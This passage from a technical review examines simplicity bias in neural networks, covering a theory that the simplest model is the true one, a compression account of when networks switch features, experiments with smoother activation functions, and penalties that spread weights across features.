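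They then trained a small network to copy three numbers from its input to its output. Its training examples lay near four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly at the other four. For comparison, they trained other networks to copy at the first four corners but give wrong answers at the other four. These networks fitted the original task equally well, but their squared weights were larger.

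The theory turns this observation into an assumption. Let $R(\beta)$ measure the complexity of a model with parameters $\beta$, for example by its squared weights, and let $B_S$ be the set of models with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. The true model is the simplest one in that set:

$$\beta^* = \arg\min_{\beta\in B_S} R(\beta).$$

Ge and colleagues study a learner that minimises the training loss plus $\lambda R(\beta)$. In their first theorem, every other model in $B_S$ is more complex than the true one by at least $\Delta$. With enough data, the learner's extra loss on the test distribution, compared with the true model, is then at most about

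$$\frac{\log n}{n}\left(A + \frac{B}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. $A$ is large if the training data contain little information about the parameters that matter in the test, and $B$ depends on how strongly the penalty pulls the learner away from the true model. Ten times as much data reduces the bound almost tenfold, and halving $\Delta$ quadruples its second term. The theorem also sets $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/\Delta$, so someone applying it would need to know $\Delta$, the gap between the true model and competing models.

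A second theorem concerns continuous families of models, some of them almost as simple as the true one. It requires any model in the family whose complexity exceeds the true model's by a small amount $\Delta$ to lie within distance $\Delta^\tau$ of the true model, with $\tau$ at least 9. As printed, this condition contradicts the others. Because the complexity measure $R$ is smooth, moving a small distance $r$ from the true model raises $R$ by at most a constant times $r$. The condition would then require $r$ to be at most a constant times $r^9$, which is false for small enough $r$. That leaves the first theorem, which covers only isolated solutions. Most neural networks have continuous families of solutions, because enlarging one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's can leave the outputs unchanged.

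The assumption about the true model matters more than these technical limits. In the example of white swans and black bears, the squared weights sum to 0.10 for the maximum-margin head and 1.00 for the head that uses only shape. By this measure, the simplest head is the maximum-margin one, which labels a black swan a bear. More photographs of white swans and black bears would only make the learner more likely to find that head.

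*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies a wider gap in such arguments. Classical learning theory proves a link between the simplicity of a whole class of models and generalisation. Recent explanations of why neural networks generalise rely on the simplicity of individual models, without a comparable proof. Ge and colleagues prove a result about individual models, but they assume the link between simplicity and truth.

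### A preference that changes with the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do not assume that the simplest model is the right one. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ images, in as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the images. You first describe a model $p$ that predicts the labels, then send whatever information the predictions leave out. The total length of this two-part code is

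$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first part is the number of bits needed to describe the model, which is the same for any number of images. The second part grows with $N$. A label adds no bits to it if the model gave that label a probability of 100%, and one bit if the model gave it a probability of 50%.

A simple model is therefore the cheaper choice for a small dataset, and a more accurate one eventually repays its longer description. If $c$ is a model's average cost per label, shape takes over from colour at

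$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{shape}} - L_{\text{colour}}}{c_{\text{colour}} - c_{\text{shape}}}.$$

Suppose the shape model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour model and is always right. If colour is right 75% of the time, encoding each label with the colour model takes 0.81 bits, and the switch to shape happens at about 1,230 images. If colour is right 99% of the time, each label takes only 0.08 bits, and the switch happens at about 12,400 images. If colour is always right, the switch never happens. This agrees with the earlier finding that exceptions to a shortcut help a network learn the harder feature.

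The same trade-off can make a network abandon a reliable feature. Suppose shape is right 85% of the time because some labels are wrong, while a complicated set of clues about where each photograph came from would predict every label. Using those clues saves 0.61 bits per label. If the clues take 10,000 more bits to describe than shape does, the network should switch to them once the dataset exceeds about 16,400 images. The reliable feature therefore dominates only within a range of dataset sizes, and collecting more data can make the network less robust.

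Marty and colleagues tested both switches on coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the first experiment, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and the digit always did. In the second, the digit predicted it correctly 85% of the time and colour alone was useless. However, each image in the second experiment also carried one of 100 small watermarks that determined which label each colour indicated, so a network that memorised the watermarks could predict every label.

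One study estimated a feature's description length by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative. The estimate was the sum of how much worse these networks predicted new labels than the final network did. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

Networks trained on the full task switched features at about the training-set sizes the theory predicted. In the first experiment, they moved from colour to the digit as the training set grew. In the second, their reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes, then fell as they moved to the watermark. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change.

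The agreement is impressive, but the theory's value for each feature's complexity came from how fast the networks learned that feature. The experiments therefore show that a network's learning speed on each feature alone predicts which one it will prefer when they compete. The evidence comes from small, fully connected networks and features that are easy to separate. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real data may interact, in which case a network may blend them instead of switching between them.

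The first experiment does not conflict with Ge and colleagues' theory, because the digit was the only feature that fitted the training labels perfectly. The second violates their assumption, because the reliable feature was simpler than the watermark but fitted the training data less well. A regulariser that makes a network use harder features might help in the first experiment by making the network switch to the digit sooner, but in the second it might make the network switch to the watermark sooner. Marty and colleagues did not test such a regulariser.

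### Measuring when simplicity helps

Chang and colleagues adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP networks directly. In the ResNet versions, they replaced the activation function with one whose smoothness depends on a setting $\beta$. A value of 1 gives the usual function, and lower values give smoother ones. They measured simplicity bias as the ratio of the outputs' response to coarse patterns in an image to their response to fine detail. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.6 in a fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised this ratio from 1.6 to 2.4.

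The table shows results after fine-tuning. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets for CIFAR-10, and iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals, here taken at camera locations not used in training. The last column is for CIFAR-10 images with small changes designed to cause errors. The iWildCam figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed animals and false identifications, and the others are accuracies. All figures are percentages.

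| Network | $\beta$ | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | iWildCam | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 27.4 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 | 91.6 | 86.9 | 27.5 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.9 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8 | 92.6 | 87.6 | 27.8 | 22.4 |

A stronger simplicity bias brought small gains on the newer CIFAR test sets and a large loss under this attack. The results on iWildCam are less clear. Chang and colleagues concluded that a weaker bias was best for a vision transformer, but they based this on the average of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. At new locations alone, the transformer's score rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 whether they strengthened or weakened the bias. The published scores have no measure of spread, so a difference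 of a point or two may be due to chance.

Teney and colleagues looked for tasks that the usual simplicity bias suits poorly. For each dataset, they used a search procedure to design the network activation function that generalised best. They measured a network's complexity by adding up all the changes in its output along a straight line from one training example to another.

On four standard image classification datasets, the search brought almost no benefit. Starting from ReLU, the most common activation function, it ended with a smooth version similar to one already widely used. When the same networks had to output the class as a number on a scale, the new functions clearly raised accuracy, and the more complex networks did better. On 16 tabular datasets, the new functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, although the best level of complexity varied by dataset.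 On one modular addition task, networks learned about ten times faster.

The usual bias may suit image classification because researchers developed these networks largely on image tasks, but this holds only while the test data resemble the training data. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, the standard network again relied entirely on the digit. An activation function chosen for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but finding that function required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. If training continued for long enough, the network still returned to relying more on the digit. These experiments used small networks, and Teney and colleagues do not claim to have a method for handling distribution shifts.

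Some researchers add a penalty that strengthens the simplicity bias. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, also follow a network's output between pairs of examples, but fit a polynomial to it. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of the term of degree $k$, their measure of complexity is

$$\text{ED} = \sum_k |c_k|\,k.$$

An output that wiggles between the two examples needs large high-degree terms, so it gets a high score. Across 27 training setups for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this score correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Penalising it improved generalisation in image and text classification, in fine-tuning models like CLIP, and in reinforcement learning.

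However, there is some evidence that reducing simplicity bias helps language models. When Gangavarapu and colleagues repeated hard examples to reduce this bias, validation loss fell.

These results concern two kinds of simplicity, so they conflict less than they seem to. Chang, Teney, Zhang and their colleagues measure how smoothly the output changes with the input, while FRR aims to change how many features contribute to the output. All four heads in the swan example are linear, so the logit changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two images, whether the head uses colour, shape or both. A network can be smooth and still use many features, so evidence that smooth networks generalise well does not show that networks should use fewer features.

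### Keeping features available

Defenders of these penalties can reply that the aim is to keep several features in use until more is known, not to identify the right one. The calculation at the start of this section partly supports this. With twenty weak features, the equal vote is still 95.4% accurate if shape reverses, whereas a shape-only classifier falls to 5%.

But a finished network with equal weights combines all the features into one prediction, and it can't drop the weak ones when their correlation with the label reverses. Training a set of different classifiers leaves more room for choice, since someone can choose among them later. A backbone that has learned many features also allows a later choice, provided that someone has the data to fit a new head. The reply is therefore more convincing for methods that make the backbone learn more features than for a penalty that only spreads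 the head's weights across them.

The reply also depends on the kept features being useful, and Addepalli and colleagues did not test FRR with severely irrelevant ones. A small calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose one hidden feature equals the label exactly, and $m$ others are independent noise with the same variance. With a single logit, giving all the weights the same size minimises the largest average reconstruction error. A head with such weights is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is 84% with one noise feature, 69% with four and 58% with twenty-five, compared with 100% using the useful feature alone.

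FRR would do this much damage only if the penalty were strong enough to outweigh the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary validation data would reveal the harm from irrelevant features, because they also lower in-distribution accuracy, but not the harm from features whose correlation with the label later reverses. Researchers could test both risks by adding known numbers of irrelevant and reversing features to a backbone, then measuring how accuracy changes with the penalty strength.
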